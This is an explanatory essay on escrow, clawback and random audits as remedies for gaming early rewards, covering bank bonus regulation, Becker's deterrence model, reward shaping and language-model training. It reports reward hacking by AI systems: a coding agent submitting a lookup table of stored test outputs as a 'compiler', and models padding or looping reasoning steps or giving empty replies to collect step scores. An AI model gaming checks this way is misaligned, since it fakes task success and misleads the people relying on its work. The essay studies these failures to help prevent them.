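# Escrow, clawback and random audits against the gaming of provisional rewards

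## Rewards paid before the work can be judged

Many kinds of work earn their reward before anyone can tell whether the work was good. A bank pays a bonus on this year's profit while the loans behind it still have years to run. A public insurer pays a hospital's bill before anyone has read the patient's file. A laboratory training a language model rewards it for writing a program that passes some tests. Each is a provisional reward, based on an early check rather than a full judgement of the work. Whoever earns such rewards can learn to satisfy the check instead of doing the work. This is called gaming or, in AI training, usually reward hacking. The main remedies are to hold back part of the reward, to reclaim rewards already given, and to audit the work at times or on items that nobody can predict.

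In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that write, run and revise programs on their own) thirty large programming tasks, each with visible tests to work against. One task was to write a C compiler, which translates code in the C language into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's agent Codex at one stage produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests. Later it ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up each test program and printed the stored answer. This version passed 97%. The search procedure around the agent favoured the highest visible score, so it selected the table over the real compiler. On a second set of tests, which the agent never saw, the real compiler had passed 43% and the table passed none.

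Zhao and colleagues had a second set of tests ready, but most ordinary software projects do not. Their later evaluation (a slower or more expensive judgement of the same work, more accurate than the early check) comes from people reading the code and working with it over time. The evaluation group METR, in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing code changes written by agents from 2024 and 2025. Acceptance by a maintainer is not a final judgement either. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed accepted changes in public projects for 90 days and found that the projects undid 6.1% of those by Codex, 14.5% of those by Devin, a rival agent, and 11.5% of those by human programmers.

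Many of those reversals may not involve gaming. People and models also make honest mistakes that an early check misses, and Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Countdown-Code* that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not by itself prove reward hacking. They count a solution as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers built to pass them. In *SpecBench*, too, outright exploits like the table were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately, so each passed its own test but they failed in combination. Taking back the reward for bad work is reasonable whether or not the cause was gaming, but a further punishment is hard to justify for an honest mistake.

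People are paid before the full verdict because they need income in the meantime and value delayed pay less than pay in hand. Models in training are also rewarded early because they improve only through feedback, which has to arrive before the next update. The training runs in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) make 600 successive updates, each from 512 fresh attempts. If every update had to wait 90 days for its verdicts, one run would take about 148 years.

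One alternative is to improve the early check, which sometimes works. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores on a database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9. On the C compiler task, the same change widened the gap by 25 points. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap also rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. Early checks are therefore least reliable on long jobs, which also take the longest to judge fully.

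### Escrow, clawback, fines and audits

Escrow means holding back all or part of a reward until the later evaluation is complete. Clawback means giving the reward at once and taking it back if the later evaluation doesn't support it. Neither leaves the agent worse off than if it had never received the reward, whereas a fine does, because it imposes a loss beyond the return of the reward.

Escrow and clawback both need a later evaluation, and evaluating everything is often too expensive, so the overseer audits only some of the work. An audit checks one piece of work or one period, and the audit rate is the probability that a given piece or period is audited. Audits make errors, and honest workers worry about false positives, in which an audit condemns honest work.

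A random audit depends on a draw that the agent cannot know before it acts. The draw can decide when someone checks an ongoing task. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) mentions the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant in the United States, which had to close because its managers could not stop staff from sleeping in the control room. An inspector who visited such a plant every Monday at nine would mainly learn how the staff behaved on Monday mornings. The task continues after each visit, so the agent can change its behaviour whenever it learns something about the date of the next one. Even the end of a visit may tell the agent that it is unlikely to be checked again soon. A random schedule therefore has to keep the agent uncertain for as long as the task lasts.

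The draw can also decide which finished items to check. A firm with a thousand expense claims on file can pull fifty of them, so each claim has the same 5% chance of being checked. Because the claims can no longer be changed, the firm can announce its selection, provided that the claimants did not know it when they wrote them. The calculation below applies directly to finished items like these. For an ongoing task, the probability of a check has to be worked out over time, because the agent can behave well one week and badly the next.

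### When gaming does not pay

Suppose that a gamed piece of work always passes the early check and earns a reward R. With probability p it then meets an audit, and the audit detects the gaming with probability d. The agent that gets caught returns R and pays a fine F. On average, gaming earns R − p·d·(R + F). Honest work earns H on average, which is less than R because honest work sometimes fails the early check. Gaming does not pay if

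R − p·d·(R + F) ≤ H,

or, solved for the audit rate, if p ≥ (R − H) / (d·(R + F)).

With R = 1, H = 0.6 and d = 0.9, clawback alone (F = 0) requires an audit rate of at least 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. If the overseer can audit only 5% of the work, 0.05 × 0.9 × (1 + F) must be at least 0.4, so the fine must be at least about 7.9 times the reward.

H and d matter as much as the fine. If honest work did better on the early check, raising H to 0.9, clawback alone would need an audit rate of only 11%. If the audits were poor, with d at 0.3, clawback alone could not deter gaming even if the overseer audited everything, because a gamer would still keep 0.7 on average, compared with 0.6 for honest work.

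This way of thinking about penalties goes back to Bentham and Beccaria in the eighteenth century, but its modern form comes from the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders, on this view, need not have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. If Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms and U the person's utility, the expected utility of the offence is

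p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − p·f. This is the left side of the condition above, with R as the income Y, R + F as the punishment f, and p·d as the chance p of getting caught.

Only the product of probability and punishment then matters. Catching people costs money, while a fine only transfers it. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) compares a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection to a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. Both have an expected value of $1,000, but the second needs far less policing. By the same reasoning, the cheapest policy for risk-neutral offenders is a tiny probability of detection and an enormous fine. Becker noted that experienced judges disagreed, believing that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, they can be right only if offenders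 like risk.

### What false positives cost honest work

Enormous fines look less attractive once audits make mistakes. Keep the same numbers, and say that H is 0.6 because honest work passes the early check six times in ten. Audits fall only on paid work, and an audit of an honest piece wrongly condemns it with probability e. Honest work now earns 0.6 × (1 − p·e·(1 + F)), and the condition becomes

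p·(1 + F) ≥ 0.4 / (0.9 − 0.6·e).

With e at 5%, the right side rises from 0.44 to 0.46. The overseer has to audit slightly more often or impose slightly larger fines, and honest work earns 2.3% less on average. With e at 20%, clawback alone requires an audit rate of 51%, and honest work earns about a tenth less.

That average loss is the same for every combination of audit rate and fine that just deters gaming. What changes is who bears it. For a false positive rate of 5%:

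| Audit rate | Fine needed | Honest pieces wrongly condemned, per 10,000 paid | Loss on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 0 | 230 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 8.2 | 25 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 45 | 5 | 46 |

In the last row, an unlucky honest worker loses as much as 77 honest pieces of work would earn on average. A large firm could absorb that loss, but a single person might well refuse the job.

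Polinsky and Shavell describe several effects of enforcement errors. Missed offences and false positives both weaken deterrence, because they narrow the gap between the risk of being punished for gaming and the risk of being punished for honest work. People who dislike risk may take excessive precautions against a wrongful finding, or give up a useful activity. And because the innocent usually far outnumber the guilty, sparing them risk can justify a much lower fine than the simple model recommends.

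### An agent cannot lose more than it has

A second obstacle to enormous fines is that offenders may be unable to pay them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either takes everything. Such people take too little care, and those below a certain level of wealth take none if they are liable for every accident they cause. Lawyers and economists say an agent has limited liability when its possible loss is capped in this way.

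In the worked example, suppose that the agent can repay the reward and owns a further 2. Raising the fine above 2 does not deter it any further, so the audit rate must be at least about 15% to prevent gaming. If the agent has spent the reward before the audit and owns nothing else, no audit rate deters it, because there is nothing to collect.

Escrow is useful here because the money never leaves the overseer's reach. For a single piece of work it guarantees only that the reward itself is recoverable. An account that holds the rewards for many pieces can do more. If the agent would forfeit the whole account when caught gaming one piece, eight earlier rewards of 1 each would supply the fine of 7.9 that a 5% audit rate requires. (Losing rewards for earlier, honest work counts as a fine and not as clawback, and false positives hurt accordingly.)

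Dickens and colleagues asked why employers do not rely much more heavily on bonds, which are sums that workers post and the firm keeps if it catches them shirking. In their model, a large enough bond deters shirking even if the firm spends nothing on monitoring, because it will still catch some shirkers by accident. Real firms rarely use explicit bonds and rely on monitoring instead. About 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and firms check every expense claim to some degree rather than checking a few and punishing abuse severely.

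Workers' lack of cash partly explains why firms do not ask them for bonds, but Dickens and colleagues note that most workers have some savings and firms do not ask even for those. The risk of punishing innocent workers also matters, though Dickens and colleagues doubt that it explains much. Another problem is that whoever holds the bond has a reason to find fault. Sending forfeited bonds to charity does not solve this, since the employer can still threaten forfeiture to extract longer hours or lower pay. Dickens and colleagues put most weight on legal limits on penalty clauses and on the damage that harsh schemes do to morale. Holding pay already earned in escrow avoids the cash problem, because the worker never has to find money in advance, but the holder still has a reason to find fault.

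### Incentives in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and strengthening the behavior that earns reward. The model in training is called the policy because it is mathematically a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The policy makes several complete attempts at each task, called rollouts, and a check scores them. In a common version, a rollout's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If three of eight programs pass their tests and earn 1 each while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.375, and each passing program has an advantage of 0.625, including one that passed by a trick. If an audit then takes back the reward for the trick, the average drops to 0.25 and that program's advantage becomes −0.25.

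The model doesn't need to know that rewards exist for this procedure to work. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to language models, but there a model's "incentive" to do something means only that the training signal makes it more likely to do it. The deterrence condition still holds under this definition. When gamed rollouts earn less on average than honest ones, training tends to shift probability from gamed rollouts to honest ones, provided that the policy produces both often enough to compare them.

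*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes how reward can rise while the number of correct answers falls. It considers training with automated checks, such as a set of tests for code, that accept all correct answers and also some wrong ones. The reward depends on how many answers the check accepts, whether or not they are correct. Suppose that acceptance rises from 50% to 70% of answers while the gamed share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 50%. Reward then rises by two fifths, while correct answers fall from 45% to 35% of the total. Gaming can also reinforce itself, because the policy generates its own training examples and a trick that produces more of the accepted answers has more influence on the next update.

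Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot show whether the accepted answers were all correct or partly gamed, because the test results would be the same either way. Monitoring those results for longer doesn't help. Information about correctness has to come from outside the tests, and an audit is one way to get it.

Some limits on penalties for people do not apply to models. A model owns nothing, so limited liability does not cap its penalties, and a trainer can subtract any number from its score. The usual training objective is an average of rewards, which makes the model risk neutral in Becker's sense, so his argument would favour rare audits with huge fines. Wang and colleagues tested this on a small chat model and found that frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines when the expected fine was the same.

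## Early credit that cancels out in reinforcement learning

A trainer can subtract any number from a learner's score, so early credit in reinforcement learning can come with an automatic deduction. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) shows why one is needed. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A learner that starts with random movements almost never reaches a distant goal, so a reward given only on arrival would leave it with nothing to learn from for a long time. They therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal. At first there was no penalty for riding away from it, and the learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on part of each circle and losing none on the rest.

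### A charge for leaving

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give early credit without this problem. Their method needs a function Φ, called the potential, which assigns a number to every state (every situation the learner can be in) according to how promising it looks. For the bicycle, Φ could rise as the distance to the goal falls. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra payment on top of the ordinary reward:

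F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here F stands for this payment, not a fine. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. If γ is 1, delay does not reduce the value. The first term adds credit for the state the learner enters, and the second subtracts credit for the state it leaves.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the method with four positions in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between positions costs 1, the last move into the goal pays 100, and γ is 1. Suppose that the trainer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right. A step right then earns 2 and a step left costs 1, so going back and forth earns 1 per loop, without limit. Now replace the bonus with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions. A step right still earns 2, but a step left costs 4. Each loop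 therefore costs 2, exactly as it would with no bonus at all. If the goal has a potential of 0, the last move pays 100 − 9 = 91. Starting from the leftmost position, the totals are:

| Route | No bonus | Bonus of 3 for each move right | Potential-based payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| One loop, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| 100 loops, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −103 |

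The potential-based totals match the ones without a bonus because the payments cancel along every route. Take an attempt that passes through the states s_0, s_1, and so on up to s_T. Discounting multiplies the payment at step t by γ^t, so the payments add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + [γ³Φ(s_3) − γ²Φ(s_2)] + … + [γ^T·Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1)·Φ(s_(T−1))].

The credit for entering s_1 is γΦ(s_1), and the charge for leaving it is the same amount. The two cancel, as they do for every later state except the last. What remains is

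γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If the final state has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s_0). This depends only on the starting state, so the learner's actions can't change it.

The γ in the reward formula corrects for discounting. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the trainer gives the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as a reward. A learner that steps from a potential of 0 to a potential of 3 and back gets 3 at once and loses 3 one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 2.7, so the learner gains 0.3 per loop. If the reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, the learner gets only 2.7 at first, and the later loss cancels it exactly.

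This is a complete clawback. The learner returns all of its early credit, whether the attempt succeeds or fails, rather than only the rewards that a later evaluation doesn't support. It keeps the full reward for the final result. An advance on wages works in much the same way. Nobody has to detect gaming, because the charge applies every time the learner leaves a state.

The same cancellation proves the theorem of Ng and colleagues. From any state s, the early credit still to come adds up to −Φ(s), whatever the learner does next. Every option loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, and the best policy with the early credit is also the best without it. As Klassen points out, the subtraction applies to all policies, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

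Payments that always cancel can still speed up learning, because they provide feedback after each step instead of only at the end. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving these payments makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives none but starts with estimates of future reward based on the potential Φ. The potential acts as a first guess about which states are worth reaching, and its usefulness depends on how good that guess is. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that potentials based on distance to the goal greatly sped up learning in simple grid worlds. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that the payments sped up learning only marginally on a humanoid robot, but that learning was much less sensitive to their size than to the size of ordinary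 bonuses.

### Conditions and limits

The potential must be zero wherever an attempt can end, or the learner keeps its last credit. Suppose that attempts in the row of four positions could also end at the fourth position, which has a potential of 9, and that the reward for reaching the goal were only 5. Stopping there would earn −3 + 9 = 6, while reaching the goal would earn −3 + 5 = 2.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) applies this condition to simulated robot tasks. A small model that handles images and text picks which of two pictures looks closer to the goal, and a second model learns a potential from these choices. Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero at the end and keep it below 0.9 elsewhere. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the final step still has a positive reward after the earlier credit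 is subtracted. If the potential just before the goal were 2, that step would give −1. The theorem would still hold, but the learner would receive a negative reward when it first reached the goal.

Müller and Kudenko also retrain the potential during training. The guarantee still holds if the credit for entering a state and the charge for leaving it use the same number. If a state had a potential of 3 when the learner entered it and only 1 when it left, the learner would keep a credit of 2. Müller and Kudenko avoid such mismatches in stored experience by recalculating all the credits and charges after each revision.

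Adamczyk and colleagues use the learner's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a factor η, as the potential. For problems small enough to list every state in a table, they proved that learning converges if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). In their experiments on 40 Atari games, a factor of about 2 worked best overall, but the proof doesn't cover this factor because the upper limit is never more than 1.

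Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding potential-based rewards is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the task. Other bonuses may change which behaviour is best. For example, a one-time bonus for picking up a key can make a detour worthwhile even though it cannot accumulate, and a bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

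Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write bonuses for small grid worlds without requiring the potential-based form. In a grid with lava to avoid, learners reached the goal in 38% of attempts with these bonuses and 64% without any, though results varied widely between runs. The language model then received a report on each failure and revised its bonuses. One automatic check flagged runs in which the average reward exceeded 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded, a sign that learners might be collecting bonuses without completing the task. On a harder task, in which the learner must find a key and open a door, the success rate was 97.6% with the revised bonuses and 2.3% without any. Bonuses without a guarantee can therefore be very useful, but someone has to check what behavior they produce.

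Potential-based payments cannot correct a faulty final reward, because they preserve whichever policy is best under that reward. The fake compiler that Zhao and colleagues describe outscored the real one on the visible tests, and adding potential-based payments to those scores would leave the fake one ahead by the same margin.

Another limit is that training may stop before it finds the best policy. Φ then affects which policy is reached, because it affects the path that learning takes. Müller and Kudenko argue that an inaccurate potential only makes learning less efficient, whereas an inaccurate reward can make the learned policy worse. But with a fixed training budget, slower learning can also produce a worse final policy.

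### Adding up step scores in language models

Reinforcement learning treats writing as a series of decisions. In the standard description, given in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word). The reward usually arrives only at the end, for example when a program checks the final answer to a maths problem. An answer with one mistake near the end then gets the same reward, zero, as one that was wrong from the start.

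Potential-based rewards would not help in the common method described earlier, which compares each rollout's total score with the average of its group. All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so the rewards would add the same −Φ(s_0) to every total, and subtracting the average would remove it. They could have an effect only in a method that assigns credit to separate parts of an answer.

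Many researchers instead use process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. They usually value a step at its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify this addition as the main cause of gaming. Like the first bicycle reward, the sum credits every step that looks good and takes nothing back. Ten steps that score 0.9 each add up to 9, and splitting the same reasoning into twenty steps with that score raises the total to 18.

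Cheng and colleagues describe a wrong answer that a model wrote in nine steps during training. The first three steps only considered how to approach the problem, and their scores added up to 2.71. The scores of the six solution steps, some of which were wrong, added up to −0.17. Training on these sums made the three opening steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely. The model would have scored 2.71 instead of 2.54 if it had stopped after the third step. Models trained in this way learned to think about problems without solving them.

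*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps to keep collecting partial credit. Its remedy is to deduct 0.3 when a model loops without reaching the exact answer. The total reward cannot fall below zero, so the deduction can cancel partial credit but cannot penalize the model further.

### Scoring an answer by its worst step

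Cheng and colleagues propose valuing an answer by its lowest step score. The worst step and every step before it receive that score as their value, and later steps receive zero. In practice, they approximate this with a weighted sum that gives low scores much more weight. Splitting the reasoning into more steps no longer raises the answer's value, because the minimum of twenty scores of 0.9 is still 0.9. In the nine-step example, every step became less likely, and the probability of the first wrong step fell the most.

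Cheng and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model built for mathematics. Training on sums collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score on five maths benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3.

At step 270, however, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so it gave these replies high scores without accounting for the lack of a solution afterward. Taking the minimum doesn't help, because a reply that attempts nothing contains no wrong step to lower the score. Cheng and colleagues saw gaming in every run that relied on step scores alone.

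They then added a check of the final answer for a random tenth of the 8,000 training problems. This resembles a 10% random audit, except that they drew the problems once for the whole run. Training was stable, and the average benchmark score rose to 53.3, compared with 48.3 when they checked every final answer and used no step scores. Nearly all of that difference came from one benchmark. On the other four, the two methods were less than one point apart on average.

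The final check could also be gamed. In a run on a related model with doubled step scores, the check began to accept long and highly repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such answers no reward, but the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

### Credit up to the first mistake

A process reward model can also be used only to locate the first mistake. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong answers and found that 88% began with at least one correct step, and that the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. Their method gives a credit of 1 to every token of a correct answer. In a wrong answer, tokens before the first mistake get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The method then subtracts the group's average from these credits to get advantages.

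The opening of an answer keeps its credit even if the answer later fails, so the guarantee for potential-based rewards doesn't apply. The model learned to exploit this. Because it labelled its own steps, it could split a large step that contained an error into many small ones and so place more text before the first mistake. It spread one short algebra problem over 26 steps.

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues stopped rewarding the last stretch before the mistake, making the unrewarded stretch as long as the question. Small steps inserted just before the mistake then mostly earned nothing, and the number of steps stayed stable. After this training, the open model Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.4% accuracy on eight maths benchmarks, compared with 34.4% when they rewarded the whole correct opening and 33.7% when they rewarded only final answers. But they chose the length of the unrewarded stretch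 by trial, and because that length is fixed for each question, padding further ahead of the mistake could still earn reward.

*CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids padding by giving no bonus for the correct opening of a wrong answer. A stronger model, the teacher, first solves the problem. If an automatic check accepts its solution, the teacher marks the first mistake in each wrong answer, and the penalty for failure applies only from that point on. When Han and colleagues instead rewarded the opening as strongly as a correct answer, answers became 30% longer on average and accuracy on maths problems fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. Ordinary training on final answers reached 61.7%.

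This approach depends on a teacher that can find the mistake. Han and colleagues tested three teachers on 100 answers, half of them wrong. People had marked the first mistake in each wrong answer. When the teachers had a correct solution for comparison, they placed the first mistake an average of 1.2 to 3.8 sentences from the human mark, and each judged at least 91 of the 100 answers correctly. When they had an incorrect solution for comparison, the strongest teacher still judged 81 answers correctly, but the other two judged only 60 and 51 correctly.

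## Bankers' and executives' bonuses held back or reclaimed

Potential-based payments automatically take back every early credit, but annual bonuses in banking traditionally had no such deduction. Suppose a banker lends £100 million to risky borrowers and receives a tenth of each year's profit. The loans earn £5 million a year for three years. In the fourth year, many borrowers default and the bank loses £30 million, so the loans lose £15 million overall. The banker still keeps the £1.5 million in bonuses from the first three years, because the fourth year's bonus cannot fall below zero.

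After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators blamed bankers' bonuses for encouraging reckless risks. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said in 2014 that pay schemes had "overvalued the present and heavily discounted the future". The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among large economies, adopted principles for bankers' pay in 2009. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) reports that all the board's member jurisdictions have since intervened in bankers' pay.

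In banking, escrow is called deferral. A deferred bonus vests when it becomes the employee's own. If the bank cancels it before then, this is called malus. Clawback refers only to reclaiming money the employee has already received.

### Deferral and clawback for bankers

The current UK rules date from October 2025, when the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority published *PS21/25* (2025). They cover "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risks. Barclays had 1,641 of them in 2017. For most of these people, a bank must defer 40% of any bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, higher-paid senior managers previously had to wait up to seven years, then keep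 the shares they received for another 6 to 12 months.

The PRA first proposed five years for senior managers. It settled on four partly because its own analysis found that about 70% of the adverse outcomes in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three.

Those figures look less reassuring when you consider the timing of the payments. The bank now defers £468,000 of a £1 million bonus, compared with £600,000 under the old rates. The deferred part can vest in instalments from the start, so a senior manager could receive £117,000 at the end of each of the four years. After three years, only the last £117,000, less than 12% of the bonus, is still in escrow, and most of the adverse outcomes have yet to appear. Under the old rules, some senior managers' deferred pay did not begin to vest until the third year.

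The PRA relies on other measures to cover the gap. It expects banks to freeze all unvested awards of anyone under an investigation that could lead to a pay cut. Banks can also cut awards from years unrelated to the failure, so one failure can reduce several years of deferred bonuses. These measures work only while the banker still has unvested pay at the bank. Once pay has vested, banks can use clawback, which in 2022 reached back seven to ten years, though the reform shortens this period for some risk takers, as A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform* notes.

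In the UK, misconduct and failures of risk management can both trigger malus or clawback, even for managers who did not commit the misconduct themselves. Mondaq's *UK bankers remuneration reform* explains that the regulators wanted banks to cut senior managers' pay for failures "on their watch" if the managers could reasonably be held responsible. The final rules require banks to consider such cuts up the management chain.

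The EU's Capital Requirements Directive similarly requires banks to defer at least 40% of a bonus, or 60% of a particularly large one, for at least four years. The minimum is five years for senior management at large banks. Banks must also be able to apply malus or clawback when an employee took part in, or was responsible for, conduct that caused significant losses.

### Pay based on misstated accounts

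The main American rule covers listed companies in every industry, but its trigger is much narrower. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10D-1 in *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) to implement part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. If a company has to correct its past accounts, it must recover any excess pay that current and former executives received over the previous three years because of the wrong figures. The rule applies whether the error came from fraud or an honest mistake, as the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) explains.

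Suppose a chief executive's bonus is 2% of profit. The company reports a profit of $500 million, pays $10 million, and later corrects the profit to $450 million. The correct bonus would have been $9 million, so the executive owes $1 million. If the company had instead paid a flat $10 million for reaching a profit of $480 million, the executive would owe all of it. In both cases the clawback recovers only the excess over the correct bonus and adds no fine.

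The rule covers two kinds of correction. A "Big R" restatement corrects an error serious enough to make the old accounts unreliable, so the company must reissue them. A "little r" restatement corrects an error that did not matter much to the old accounts but would distort the current ones if the company left it alone or corrected it all at once. According to Mondaq's *SEC adopts final rules on compensation clawbacks*, the SEC's economists argued that covering both would reduce managers' incentive to label a serious misstatement as a minor one. The law firm Latham & Watkins argues in *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* that the SEC went further than the statute allows, because Congress authorised recovery only after "material noncompliance" with reporting requirements.

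### An account that pays out gradually

Both sets of rules attach conditions to bonuses that companies design themselves. *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix, Sadzik and Sannikov, 2012) works out what the whole contract should look like if a chief executive can both slack off and temporarily inflate profits. The solution is an incentive account, in which the company holds the executive's pay in escrow, partly as its own shares and partly as cash, and releases it gradually.

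The account needs regular rebalancing because a fall in the share price weakens the incentive to work. Suppose the account holds $60 in shares and $40 in cash, and the executive needs 60% of it in shares to have enough incentive to work. If the share price halves, the shares are worth $30 and make up only 43% of the remaining $70. The company then exchanges $12 of the cash for new shares, which brings the shares to $42, or 60% of the account. The executive pays for these shares out of the account, so the exchange does not compensate for the loss.

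Gradual vesting reduces the incentive to inflate profits. An executive who could sell every share on the last day of work would gain from pushing up the price just before leaving, so the account continues to pay out after retirement, when the share price has had time to reflect the company's actual profits.

### How long to hold a bonus

Delaying a bonus allows more time to learn about the banker's work, but the banker values late pay less than early pay. Hoffmann and colleagues study this trade-off in a model where poor risk management raises the chance that the bank fails, and the bonus depends on the bank's survival. A simpler version of the model shows how to find the best length of delay.

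Suppose that careful work costs the banker an effort worth c. Careless work saves the effort but leaves a fault, which comes to light within T years with probability D(T). The bank pays a bonus B after T years if no fault has appeared. The banker values each pound at a fraction β of its worth for every year of delay, so the bonus is worth β^T·B today. A careful banker always receives it, and a careless one receives it with probability 1 − D(T). Care therefore pays if

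β^T·B·D(T) ≥ c, or B ≥ c / (β^T·D(T)).

In this example, c is £100,000 and β is 0.9, on the assumption that the bank itself doesn't mind when it pays. In the table, the 70% for four years is the PRA's figure for adverse outcomes, and the other probabilities are made up to fit with it.

| Years of deferral | Chance that the fault has appeared | Value today of £1 paid then | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
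| 1 | 10% | £0.90 | £1,111,000 |
| 2 | 25% | £0.81 | £494,000 |
| 3 | 45% | £0.73 | £305,000 |
| 4 | 70% | £0.66 | £218,000 |
| 5 | 80% | £0.59 | £212,000 |
| 6 | 86% | £0.53 | £219,000 |
| 7 | 90% | £0.48 | £232,000 |

Holding the bonus back for five years is cheapest. Each extra year of waiting cuts the bonus's value by 10%, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of detection by more than a ninth of its current level. The fifth year raises the chance by a seventh, but the sixth raises it by only about a thirteenth.

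A more impatient banker should be paid sooner. If β is 0.8, the best deferral period is four years, with a bonus of £349,000. Deferring the bonus for seven years would require raising it to £530,000.

### Why a mandatory delay can backfire

A bank's shareholders can do this calculation too, but Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the prospect of a bailout gives a regulator reason to set the length for them. If taxpayers will absorb part of the losses, shareholders gain less from careful management than society does, so they pay for too little of it.

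Making banks defer bonuses for longer does not remove that motive. Shareholders still decide how strong the banker's incentives should be, and they can change any part of the contract that the rule leaves open. Suppose careful work is worth £220,000 to the shareholders in the example and £400,000 to society. Without a deferral rule, they would offer a five-year bonus of £212,000 and get a careful banker. Under a seven-year rule, the same care would cost them £232,000, more than it is worth to them, so they would do better to pay a plain salary and accept careless work.

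Hoffmann and colleagues treat a deferral rule as a tax on the bank's choice of incentives. Its effect depends on whether it taxes high or low levels of care more heavily. For moderate rules, that depends on the labour market. When competition for bankers is strong, rival offers fix the total value of the pay package, and the bank can strengthen incentives only by paying later, when more is known. If a bank would choose three years of deferral for moderate care and four for great care, a four-year minimum makes moderate care more expensive and leaves the cost of great care unchanged, which gives the bank a reason to choose great care.

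When competition is weak, the bank can also get more care by raising the bonus. A bigger bonus costs more to delay, so even a moderate required delay may reduce care. Very long delays reduce care in every version of the model, because the cost of delaying large bonuses eventually outweighs the other effects.

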